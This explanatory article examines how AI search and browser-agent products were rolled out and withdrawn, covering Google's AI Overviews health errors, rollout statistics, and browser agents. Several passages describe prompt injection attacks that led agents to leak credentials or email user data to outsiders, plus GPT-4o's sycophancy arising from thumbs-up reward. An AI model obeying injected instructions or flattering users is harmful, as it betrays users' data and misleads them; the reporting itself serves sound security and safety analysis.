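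In a post on 30 May, Google explained the answer about eating rocks. Practically nobody had ever searched for "How many rocks should I eat?", and hardly any websites discuss the question seriously. But the satirical newspaper The Onion had written about it, and a geological software company had republished the article on its site. The search engine found that page, and the model summarised it accurately. The pizza advice came from a joke on a discussion forum. Google admitted that the model had misread a page in a small number of other cases.

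Google argued that AI Overviews rarely "hallucinate" as other chatbots do, because the system only shows information that top web results support. That may be a fair description of the rocks answer, but it is a weak defence, because it places the fault in judging which pages to trust, something Google had been doing for 25 years.

Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical queries and stopped showing overviews for them. It limited the use of satire, and of user-generated content such as forum posts where this could mislead. It also restricted overviews for queries where they weren't helpful, with extra restrictions for health. These are good fixes in principle because each covers a class of errors rather than a single answer that appeared in a screenshot. The rocks answer had already disappeared by the time Platformer published.

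### Why the volunteers did not find it

Google said it had tested the feature extensively before launch by having people try to break it, running it on samples of typical queries and trying it on a share of real search traffic. But it added that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature" and that some of them were typing nonsense to produce errors.

People who join a waiting list for an AI experiment are likely to be keen on AI, and to ask it the long, complicated questions it is supposed to be good at. They also expect an experiment to make mistakes. A volunteer who gets a silly answer might press a feedback button or shrug. A member of the public who gets the same answer from Google, without having asked for an AI, posts it online, and then thousands of strangers try to get a sillier one. The launch itself created much of the demand for questions about eating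 rocks, so a sample of earlier searches could not have contained them. (A small trial can also miss rare faults by chance, whoever takes part.)

This explains the error about rocks better than the one about presidents. Platformer agreed that some of the queries were odd, but noted that people ordinarily ask about presidents' religion or how to make cheese stick to pizza, and that the old search engine had handled both. Google's choice of volunteers doesn't fully excuse the errors either, because the March trial used people who had not volunteered. Google hasn't said whether nobody typed these questions in those two months, or whether somebody did and the report led to no action, as happened with Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney.

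Platformer's main criticism was that Google could have started with "a few narrow categories" but launched more broadly. Google had limited SGE by restricting who could see it, but a company can also restrict which queries trigger a search feature. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Shows For Only 15% Queries, Down From 84%* (2024) reported estimates from BrightEdge, which sells search-marketing software, that SGE had produced a summary for 84% of the queries it tracked and AI Overviews for less than 15%. By that estimate, Google cut the share of queries that triggered a summary by more than four-fifths while greatly widening the audience.

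Although that headline appeared three weeks after the launch, most of the fall wasn't a reaction to the glue answer. TechRadar's *Is your search getting better?* traced the decline back to April, before the launch. The drop after the scandal was much smaller, from 11% to under 7% during June, according to BrightEdge figures in Search Engine Land. If the year of testing taught Google where not to show an overview, it therefore probably did protect the company from a good deal of criticism, because people can't post screenshots of answers that never appeared.

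Google had also narrowed AI Overviews by category, but it cut healthcare much less than restaurants or travel. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews visibility drops, only shows for 15% of queries* gives BrightEdge's estimates by industry. Between January and May 2024, the share of restaurant queries with an overview fell from 36% to under 1%, and the share of travel queries fell from 30% to under 1%. Healthcare fell only from 76% to 63% and remained the category with the most overviews. A company that was limiting harm would have to consider both how likely a mistake is and how much damage it could do. Overviews may make fewer mistakes about medicine, because the web has plenty of reliable medical pages to summarise, but a medical mistake can do far more damage than a mistake about a restaurant.

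Reid told staff in June that Google would not hold back AI features over occasional problems, CNBC reported. The company would take thoughtful risks, test extensively and respond quickly, according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*.

### From 7 countries to 229

The retreat was brief. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that Google expanded the feature from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025. By July 2025 it had 2 billion monthly users. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 2.5 billion for autumn 2026.

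Estimates of how often an overview appears depend heavily on the queries in the sample. Fortune (2025) reported a Pew Research Center figure from a study of Google searches in March 2025. Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 queries that were trending in the United States, half of them about sport.

| Period | Queries in the sample | Share with an AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| SGE test | Tracked by BrightEdge | 84% |
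| Around the May 2024 launch | Tracked by BrightEdge | 15% or less |
| End of June 2024 | Tracked by BrightEdge | under 7% |
| March 2025 | Google searches in Pew's study | 18% |
| March–April 2026 | Trending queries, typed in by Xu and colleagues | 13.7% |

The last row does not mean that overviews became rarer after 2025, because it covers trending queries, which are mostly a few words long, such as a team's name. Xu and colleagues found that 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions produced an overview.

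Google has since added AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of search that had 75 million daily users by the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described AI Overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless search experience". Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reports that Pichai said in October that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches, and that AI features were behind the fastest growth in Google searches in five years. Commercially, launching in May 2024 and fixing things later seems to have worked very well.

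### Two liver searches

In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of medical answers in AI Overviews. Its reporters had run a range of health searches and shown the results to charities and medical experts. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* summarises what they found:

- One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said it could leave patients too unwell for treatment.
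- Another listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which is wrong.
- Stephen Buckley of the charity Mind said that some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice".

The Guardian also searched for the normal range of liver blood tests. The overview gave many numbers but did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so a person with liver disease might wrongly think they were healthy and put off further care.

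Google removed the overviews for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* confirmed the removals but did not report any for the cancer or mental-health answers. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) noted that Google kept overviews for health searches in general. Google justified this by saying that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples, and that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and was supported by good websites. It had also told the Guardian that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots.

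Google may have been right about some of the disputed answers. Having clinicians check complaints is sensible, and more careful than deleting whatever a newspaper dislikes. But Google does not comment on individual removals, so outsiders can't tell why the liver answers failed the review and the pancreatic cancer answer apparently passed.

This was a tiny, partial rollback. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reported that slightly reworded versions of the same liver questions could still bring up an overview. In 2024 Google had said it doesn't simply fix queries one by one. In 2026 outsiders could check only one part of its response, a fix to two queries, although the company said it also works on "broad improvements" when overviews lack context.

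People outside Google raised this problem too, and Google's clinicians reviewed "what's been shared with us". The excuse that nobody asks such things, which had worked for the answer about rocks, did not apply here, because people with a blood test result want to know what is normal. Gregory's follow-up, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found that Google did not display a warning when it first showed users medical advice. That June, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

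### Right more often, harder to check

The New York Times commissioned Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how often AI Overviews are correct. Oumi ran the same 4,326 searches in October 2025, when the feature used Gemini 2, and in February 2026, after Google had moved it to Gemini 3. The answers were 85% accurate in the first round and 91% in the second, so the error rate fell by about two-fifths in four months.

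The links got worse over the same period. Oumi called a correct answer "ungrounded" if the linked websites did not completely support it, as Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) explains. That applied to 37% of the correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Multiplying these figures out gives the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported:

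- Gemini 2: 0.85 × 0.63 ≈ 54%
- Gemini 3: 0.91 × 0.44 ≈ 40%

After the upgrade, a reader who clicked through to check an answer was therefore less likely to find confirmation, even though the answer was more likely to be right. This is also hard to reconcile with Google's 2024 claim that overviews show only information backed up by top web results.

Google replied that the study had "serious holes", and Ortiz describes Google's objections in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*. The questions came from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, and Google said some of the benchmark's official answers are wrong. It also objected that Oumi used one AI model, HallOumi, to grade another, and that the questions don't resemble real searches.

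The objection about real searches is strong. SimpleQA contains only questions that made one of OpenAI's older models hallucinate, so the benchmark is deliberately hard, and the error rate on ordinary searches is probably lower than 9%. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the point "somewhat valid", but said that outside tests are crucial and that researchers have no better access than the public search page.

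Later evidence partly supports Google on the grader. Agnoli and colleagues compared HallOumi's ratings of 100 statements from overviews with those of human coders and found 19 disagreements. In 16 of them, the coders thought the linked pages supported the statement, while HallOumi rated it unsupported. Oumi's 56% is therefore probably too high. But Oumi assessed both versions of Gemini the same way, and a strict grader should have affected both results, so its strictness less easily explains the increase.

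Google could settle much of this by publishing its own error rates. In 2024 it said its tests had found overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts it has long shown above search results, but it gave no number for either. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology told Ortiz that Google still had not published comprehensive, independently verified figures.

### One in 7 million and one in 11

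Google did give one number in its May 2024 post, saying it had found a content policy violation on "less than one in every 7 million unique ..." that produced an overview. Oumi's 9% is about one in 11, which is more than 600,000 times higher. Both rates can be correct because Google's counts only violations of its content policies.

The same product can have very different failure rates, depending on which failures are counted and which queries are tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overviews appear on 70 million different queries in a month, and Google finds nine that break its rules against obscene or potentially harmful content. That is one in 7.8 million. Suppose also that 3% of the overviews contain a plain factual error, such as the wrong year for a battle. That makes 2.1 million wrong answers, hardly any of which break a content rule. If an outside tester then picks 4,000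 questions that language models are known to struggle with and finds 360 errors, the error rate in that test is 9%.

Google's figure also counts only the violations that Google found. If the company had noticed one in a thousand, there would have been 9,000 violations instead of nine, and the true rate would be about one in 7,800. The figure also counts unique queries, so a harmful answer to a question that 200,000 people asked would count once, the same as one that a single person saw.

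As safety evidence, the one in 7 million figure mainly shows how often Google catches flagrantly forbidden content. It is very little help in judging an answer like the liver ranges, which looks respectable but may still hurt someone. The 9% figure is evidence about reliability on obscure facts, where most errors are harmless, and neither figure measures how many people were harmed.

Multiplying an error rate by all of Google's traffic adds more uncertainty. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) estimates about 616 million wrong answers a day by applying Oumi's 9% error rate to 5 trillion searches a year and assuming that half of them produce an overview. Using Pew's figure of 18% instead of half lowers the total to about 222 million. Both totals also assume that people ask Google the kind of questions that OpenAI's testers chose to fool a chatbot.

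### Health answers in September 2026

More recent audits come closer to measuring harm. Agnoli and colleagues sent Google 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations. Doctors had written marking schemes for these conversations, which include specific false or dangerous statements that a good answer must avoid. An AI grader applied the schemes. In an earlier comparison, this grader had agreed with doctors slightly better than the doctors agreed with one another.

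Doctors had named at least one such statement for 2,065 of the questions that produced a usable overview. One example was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Google's overview made at least one of the listed statements in 22.2% of those cases. That is about 460 overviews, or about 13% of all 3,474 usable ones. Google did much better on emergencies, where 94.9% of the relevant answers sent people for care with appropriate urgency. The low overall score of 38.2% is somewhat unfair to a short summary, because most of the marks lost for accuracy were for omissions and the marking schemes were written for chatbots that give longer answers.

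The cited pages again often failed to support the answers. After correcting for HallOumi's strictness, Agnoli and colleagues estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of checkable statements. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child's bumped head, the overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice. Better-supported answers didn't give better medical advice either, since answers with no sources scored about as well as the rest. The model may be answering largely from its training and adding links afterwards, though the study can't confirm this.

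Xu and colleagues reached a much more favorable result. They split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11% of them. Health had the highest rate of support among the 19 subjects, at 94.8% of claims. But the health sample contained only 74 overviews and came from short, popular searches, while half of the HealthBench questions are at least 31 words long. Google may well be reliable on easy health questions and much less so on complicated ones, which would be worrying because Google is proud that people now ask longer questions. Researchers also found problems in another sensitive subject that September. *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) presents Australian research and states the finding in its title.

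Google can withhold overviews. In the spring of 2026, Xu and colleagues got overviews for 7.5% of trending queries about politics and 26.6% of those about health. Some of that gap may reflect Google's policy of avoiding overviews on breaking news. But eight months after the Guardian's investigation, Google showed overviews for 96.4% of the HealthBench questions, which include questions about emergencies and drug doses. Agnoli and colleagues urged Google to switch the feature off when a medical question becomes too complex or risky, which they called "an easy step".

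## What can a staged rollout catch, and what does it miss?

Google's trial of AI Overviews was a staged rollout, in which a company releases a product to progressively larger groups of users and can stop between steps. The trial lasted about a year but missed errors that the public found within two weeks. Some of this was predictable, because a trial on a small group finds common faults easily but can provide little evidence about rare ones, and some faults don't appear in a small group at all.

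### From staff to everyone

Companies skip steps or change the order, but a full rollout goes roughly like this:

1. Employees use the product in their own work, while security staff attack it on purpose. The company counts wrong answers, crashes and successful attacks. Any serious fault that staff can reproduce should stop the release, because waiting costs least at this point.
2. Invited testers get access, often through a waiting list. The company reads their complaints and the product's logs, mainly to find uses that nobody had planned for. If a new kind of failure turns up, the next group should wait until the company can test for it.
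3. A small random share of ordinary users gets the product, perhaps 1%. The company compares their rate of complaints and errors with the rate among everyone else, and halts if the gap exceeds a margin that it set beforehand.
4. Certain countries or paying customers follow. The company learns how the product copes with other languages, local laws and heavy traffic. A failure that is much more common in one group should keep the product away from similar groups.
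5. Everyone gets access. The company keeps counting incidents, but the only way left to stop is to withdraw something people already use.

A random share gives the best statistics, because its members didn't volunteer and the company has a fair comparison group.

Each step needs a stopping rule, meaning a result, chosen in advance, that would halt the release. Without one, the steps are only a timetable, and anyone who wants a delay has to argue for it after executives have announced a date. (Bing's preview kept adding users on its original plan while the chatbot was misbehaving.)

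### What 10,000 clean sessions prove

Suppose a trial produces 10,000 sessions and no failures. Medical researchers have a shortcut for such cases called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if none of n people in a drug trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n.

The derivation is short. If each session fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n sessions are clean is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the value of p at which a clean trial would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

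(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a staged rollout runs 10,000 sessions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million sessions a day, a rate that high would produce about 30,000 failures a day.

This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, the rule can make side effects that a trial never observed look more common than they are. Likewise, a trial with no failures doesn't prove that 30,000 will occur each day.

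By the same rule, a company with 100 million sessions a day would need 300 million clean sessions to show, with equal confidence, that a failure happens no more than once a day. That is three days of full public use, more than any pilot can supply. If even one such failure a day is intolerable, the company needs other evidence, such as results from deliberate attacks on the product, or it has to remove the ability that makes the failure possible.

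*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a small test to predict rare dangerous answers across a much larger set of questions. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a question that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one on the thousandth try. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, measured the probability of a dangerous answer to each test question instead of recording one pass or fail. They then took the ten questions with the highest probabilities and extended the trend. For example, they could estimate how bad the worst question in 100,000 would be from the difference between the worst in 100 and the worst in 1,000.

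For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, forecasts based on 900 questions came within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 questions in 86% of cases. That is crude but useful, because without a forecast, 900 clean answers would be enough to conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 300. Across all the sample sizes tested, the forecast for the worst question was too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous direction for an error.

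The method accounts for the size of the trial but not for who takes part. Jones and colleagues assumed that the public's questions would come from the same distribution as the test questions, and that attackers would not adapt.

### When a clean trial misleads

The rule of three makes a similar assumption, that each session is an independent draw from the traffic the product will get later. If 200 enthusiasts produced all 10,000 sessions, the effective sample size for a fault that depends on who is asking is closer to 200 than to 10,000, and the rule's upper limit on the fault rate becomes about 3/200, or 1.5%.

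Companies sometimes choose unrepresentative testers for good reasons. When Anthropic piloted a browser extension that lets Claude act on websites, it asked for people whose setups weren't safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* also advised them to avoid sites involving financial, legal or medical information. This protected the testers, but it also excluded the people a failure could harm most.

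A test can also record zero failures because nobody noticed them. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they studied, and for how long. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries as an example. If 99% of a city's residents say they had no burglary, burglary is at least rare there, but if only 10% say so and the rest don't answer, the evidence is much weaker. If testers report only one in ten failures, the ceiling on the failure rate after 10,000 sessions with no reported failures rises from 1 in 3,333 to 1 in 333, which is 300,000 failures a day in the example above.

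Attackers are a worse problem because their share of the traffic can grow with the product. Hardly any criminal will spend a week working out how to rob the users of a 1,000-person pilot, but that effort may be well worth it once the product has access to the email of millions. The failure rate then rises because the product has become popular, which nobody could have predicted from any number of pilot sessions without an attack. Red-teamers, professional testers who play the attacker, can partly make up for the lack of real attackers in the pilot.

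Some harms build up too slowly for a short trial to catch. A person who comes to rely on a chatbot's judgement may have a hundred sessions that each look fine. If a company runs a two-week trial and asks users whether they liked the answers, it may even count the problem as a success, as OpenAI found with a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. A longer trial helps only if the company measures the right thing. In a browser pilot, for example, the company won't record cases where private information is moved from one website to another unless it has decided to count them as failures.

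### Five rollouts compared

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity released five search and browsing products in quite different ways.

| Product | First release outside the company | First group | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search | 25 July 2024, as SearchGPT | 10,000 users | All logged-in users, 16 December 2024 |
| Claude web search | 20 March 2025 | All paying users in the United States | Other developers' products, 7 May 2025 |
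| Comet (Perplexity) | 9 July 2025 | Subscribers at $200 a month and some people from a waitlist | Free to everyone, 2 October 2025 |
| Claude's Chrome extension | August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers | All paid plans as a beta, December 2025; general availability, August 2026 |
| Atlas (OpenAI) | 21 October 2025 | Anyone with a Mac; agent mode for paying users | Immediate |

ChatGPT search came closest to a textbook staged rollout. Its prototype, SearchGPT, had 10,000 users, according to Goldman's *OpenAI's new SearchGPT takes aim at Google* (2024). According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024), subscribers and people on the SearchGPT waitlist got access on 31 October 2024, everyone with an account on 16 December, and everyone else on 5 February 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT internet search to all users* (2024) presented the December step as an escalating challenge to Google.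 Oman Observer's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT search engine* reports that ChatGPT had over 250 million monthly users by the October launch, which is over 25,000 times as many as the prototype had.

The prototype test may reveal less about the final product than its size suggests. OpenAI trained the October search model partly on the outputs of o1-preview, which it released in September, so the July testers were probably using a different model. When the model changes, the count of clean sessions has to restart from zero, at least for faults that come from the model. OpenAI credited the testers' feedback but published no error rate or condition for moving to the next step.

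Anthropic released web search 140 days after OpenAI did, and released it straight to every paying customer in the United States. Anthropic's *Claude can now search the web* called this a "feature preview". Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, thought the feature was "sorely needed", since ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok already had it. He was surprised that Anthropic gave no details of how it worked.

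Five months later, Anthropic initially limited its browser extension to 1,000 people, probably because the extension was riskier. A malicious web page can make a search tool give a bad answer, but it can make an extension delete someone's email. Judging Anthropic's safety culture by the size of the first group would therefore lead to opposite conclusions from two products launched in the same year.

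Comet and Atlas are full browsers with a built-in AI agent that clicks, types and fills in forms for the user. For 85 days, only some people could use Comet. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI agents, five of them browser-based, put Comet's autonomy at the top of the range because users could not easily intervene once it had started a task. The survey found no published safety evaluation of Comet, so outsiders had no measure on which to base a stopping rule.

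OpenAI released Atlas nineteen days after Comet became free. OpenAI skipped a pilot group and made the browser available worldwide to free and paying users, but it limited agent mode, the riskiest part, to paying users (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). The agent could not run code, download files or install extensions, and it paused on banking sites until the user was watching. OpenAI said it had done thousands of hours of red-teaming but that its safeguards "will not stop every attack". Unlike a small pilot group, limits on what a product can do protect the first users as well as later ones.

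OpenAI has since closed Atlas and moved its functions into the ChatGPT app. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the browser's last day. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, attributed the decision to consolidation, as OpenAI was cutting side projects. The closure therefore does not appear to have been a safety withdrawal. The replacement can log into accounts and download files, so in that respect OpenAI gave its agent more freedom than it had when Atlas launched.

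None of these products had a publicly announced trial on a random share of users, unlike Google's AI Overviews, which had one in March 2024. Their early users were volunteers, subscribers and people on waiting lists. The companies may have run random trials without announcing them, but outsiders can't use those trials as evidence.

### The attack rates for Claude's extension

Anthropic's extension is the most useful of the five cases, because the company published how often prompt injection attacks succeeded at each stage. In these attacks, somebody hides instructions in a web page or email to make the agent act against its user.

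| Date | Setup | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Without the new safeguards | 123 cases | 23.6% |
| August 2025 | Pilot version | Same cases | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, improved safeguards | Automated attacker with 100 tries per environment | 1.4% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, newer safeguards | Internal mix of known techniques | under 0.08% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, safeguards of November 2025 | Harder attacks from professional red-teamers | 16.7% |
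| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, current safeguards | Same harder attacks | 0.3% |

At the start, Anthropic said it wanted to get the rates "much closer to zero" before releasing the extension more widely. Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when it would be wise to release such a product without complete protection. He noted that the figure applied to an autonomous mode that Anthropic didn't recommend. By default, the extension asked before doing anything risky.

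In November, Anthropic opened the extension to all subscribers on its Max plan, citing the improved results as part of the reason. It added that a 1% success rate was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. This is roughly how a staged rollout should work. The company named a fault, kept the group of users small while working on the problem, and expanded access after the measurements improved.

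The November decision looks less safe after the harder 2026 test than it did at the time. The setup that had let through 1.4% of attacks now let through 16.7%. Anthropic had changed the model's settings and the grading in between, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the gap probably comes from better attacks. An attack success rate depends on the attackers as well as the product. Anthropic could easily have left this result out, and it deserves credit for publishing it.

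The current figures need the same caution. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported no successful attacks against several newer models with the current safeguards, but didn't give the number of attempts. In November the company had made between about 2,200 and 3,200 attempts per setup. By the rule of three, 3,000 failed attacks would put an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the success rate, and only for attacks like those in the test. Anthropic also used some of the improvement to give the agent more freedom. The extension now automatically approves actions that a check classifies as safe, unless the user switches this off.

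### Did the slower rollouts have fewer incidents?

Researchers have reported security weaknesses in all three browser products, whether the company widened access over several months or skipped the pilot altogether.

Problems with Comet appeared early. The AI Agent Index lists several prompt injection weaknesses that researchers found in it in 2025, including some that could extract data from connected services. In June 2026 the security firm LayerX got AI browsers to ignore their safeguards by convincing them they were playing a game. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that all six tools LayerX tested leaked data and that most of the vendors hadn't yet fixed the problem. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Atlas and Comet among the six.

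Claude's Chrome extension also had problems, despite its slow start. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* described a weakness that outside researchers found and Anthropic fixed. It put the number of users at 3,000,000, based on the Chrome Web Store. Anthropic made the fixes in early 2026, when it still called the extension a beta, so the beta apparently had roughly 3,000 times as many users as the pilot.

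In September, researchers showed that one malicious browser extension could take over the AI assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome (Ofonagoro, 2026, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*). Some of the demonstrated attacks could reach files, sensors and browser data, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026). The same weakness reached users in all five products, although the companies had released them at very different speeds.

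More time with ordinary users probably wouldn't have exposed the flaw, because ordinary users don't attack their own browsers. Some of these faults lie in the design. Browsers have long followed a same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data, but an agent that works across several sites can carry information between them. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) found that current AI browsers frequently break this rule. A longer waiting list could not have fixed that, but the researchers changed the design of an open-source browser by adding a guard, which removed every violation on their benchmark and increased the running time by only about 2% to 6%.

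Expert testing before launch can also find weaknesses that a pilot wouldn't. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack Comet, and the firm found four. In one demonstration, the agent collected a user's emails and sent them to an outsider. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) quotes Perplexity's security lead as saying that the company fixed the weaknesses before launch. The audit became public 226 days after Comet's release, and the AI Agent Index recorded no third-party testing for Comet. Perplexity had been more careful than outsiders could tell, though researchers still found new weaknesses within months.

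Incident counts can't settle the comparison, because they depend on how hard people look. The Index found known incidents or security concerns for eight of its 30 products. One was Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, the only product with public information in all eight of the survey's safety categories. Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in just one category, but only Manus was among the eight products with known incidents or concerns. Most of the reports about browsers describe demonstrations by researchers, so they are little help in estimating how many users lost anything.

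The best argument for the slow rollout is that it exposed fewer people to attacks while the safeguards were weaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extension has 3 million users and one in 1,000 encounters a hidden instruction each month, for a total of 3,000 attacks. In Anthropic's November test, 10.7% of attacks succeeded against an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the old safeguards. At that rate, 321 attacks would succeed each month, compared with 42 against Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards. Anthropic probably prevented some harm by keeping the first group small until the better version was ready, even if the number of published weaknesses is no lower. But if real attackers were as good as the professionals of 2026, about 500 attacks a month would have succeeded against the improved version.

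### What the waitlist is for

A company may use a waitlist because it is being careful, lacks the computing power to serve everyone, or wants publicity. These reasons look much the same from outside, so the useful evidence is what determines when the company lets more people in.

Perplexity first gave Comet to users who paid $200 a month or came off the waitlist, and said that it was "the most sought-after AI product of the year" no matter how quickly the company sent out invitations, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Nicoud's *When my browser booked dinner and emailed my husband* reports that a week after the launch, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, wrote that demand for invitations gave him "the early Gmail launch vibes". That sounds like marketing, but a shortage of computing power would also explain why the most expensive plan came first, and Perplexity has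 published nothing that would show which explanation is right. The audit shows that the company took some care, but nothing public connects the audit to the pace of the invitations.

OpenAI gave search to subscribers before free users, which saves computing power and sells subscriptions whether or not it is also cautious. (When a lab restricts a model with strong hacking ability to selected organisations, the aim is different again, since it wants to keep the model from attackers.)

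Anthropic's limit of 1,000 people is harder to explain by anything other than caution. A few thousand more users would hardly have strained its computers, and it published an unflattering number alongside the invitation. But its motives were mixed. It called the work "especially urgent" because other companies' browser agents were already appearing, and it drew its testers from a premium plan. It also never gave a figure for "much closer to zero". Access to the extension stayed limited at 11.2% and expanded at 1.4%, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether 5% would have been low enough to expand it.

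## What does a rollback reveal about the company that makes it?

A slow rollout gives a company several chances to stop before most people have the product. Once everyone has it, the company can only take it back. A rollback is an admission that something went wrong, and it often comes with an explanation, so outsiders can learn things about the release process that a smooth launch would never bring out. It helps to ask five questions about one:

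1. Who noticed the fault? If the company's own monitoring found it, the company was looking. If users or reporters found it first, detection depended on the fault being strange enough for people to post.
2. How soon did the company recognise the fault, and how soon did it stop most of the effect? Both times depend on the kind of fault. A racist post is obvious within minutes, while flattery can pass for good service.
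3. How fully did the company undo it? It can withdraw a whole model, limit its use, as Microsoft did by capping Bing's conversations, or remove a few bad answers, as Google did with its liver summaries.
4. What did it explain? A useful explanation identifies the check that failed and the decision that let the product through. "A bug" does neither.
5. Did the promised changes follow? This takes longest to answer, and a well-written apology can't fake it.

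### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

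OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates:

1. Engineers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it on examples of ideal answers.
2. The model writes its own answers to many prompts. Several reward signals score each answer, for example on whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.
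3. Training adjusts the model so that higher-scoring answers become more likely.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while the thumbs data score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs data make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The order flips once the thumbs data's share rises above one-third. This can happen without anyone deciding that the model should flatter people, and while the main signal still ranks the honest answer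 higher.

### The testers who thought it was off

The update looked good in OpenAI's automated tests and in its A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI had tried several candidate versions on users, who preferred the answers of one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

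The A/B test could hardly have caught this fault, because it measured what users liked, and OpenAI had partly trained the model on the same thing. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test specifically for it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

The people best placed to catch the fault were expert testers, who talk to each new model at length in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some had doubts, but the two accounts differ on how specific those doubts were. According to OpenAI, the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some testers worried more about tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the employees who spoke to the Times said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users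 with over-the-top language, and that it created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both accounts may be true if the discussion on Slack never reached the formal test results. Launching despite testers' vague unease is an understandable mistake, since they are probably uneasy about something in every model. But if the responsible team had already identified a fault that the company's own rules discouraged, the launch would show that OpenAI gave user numbers more weight than its experts' judgment.

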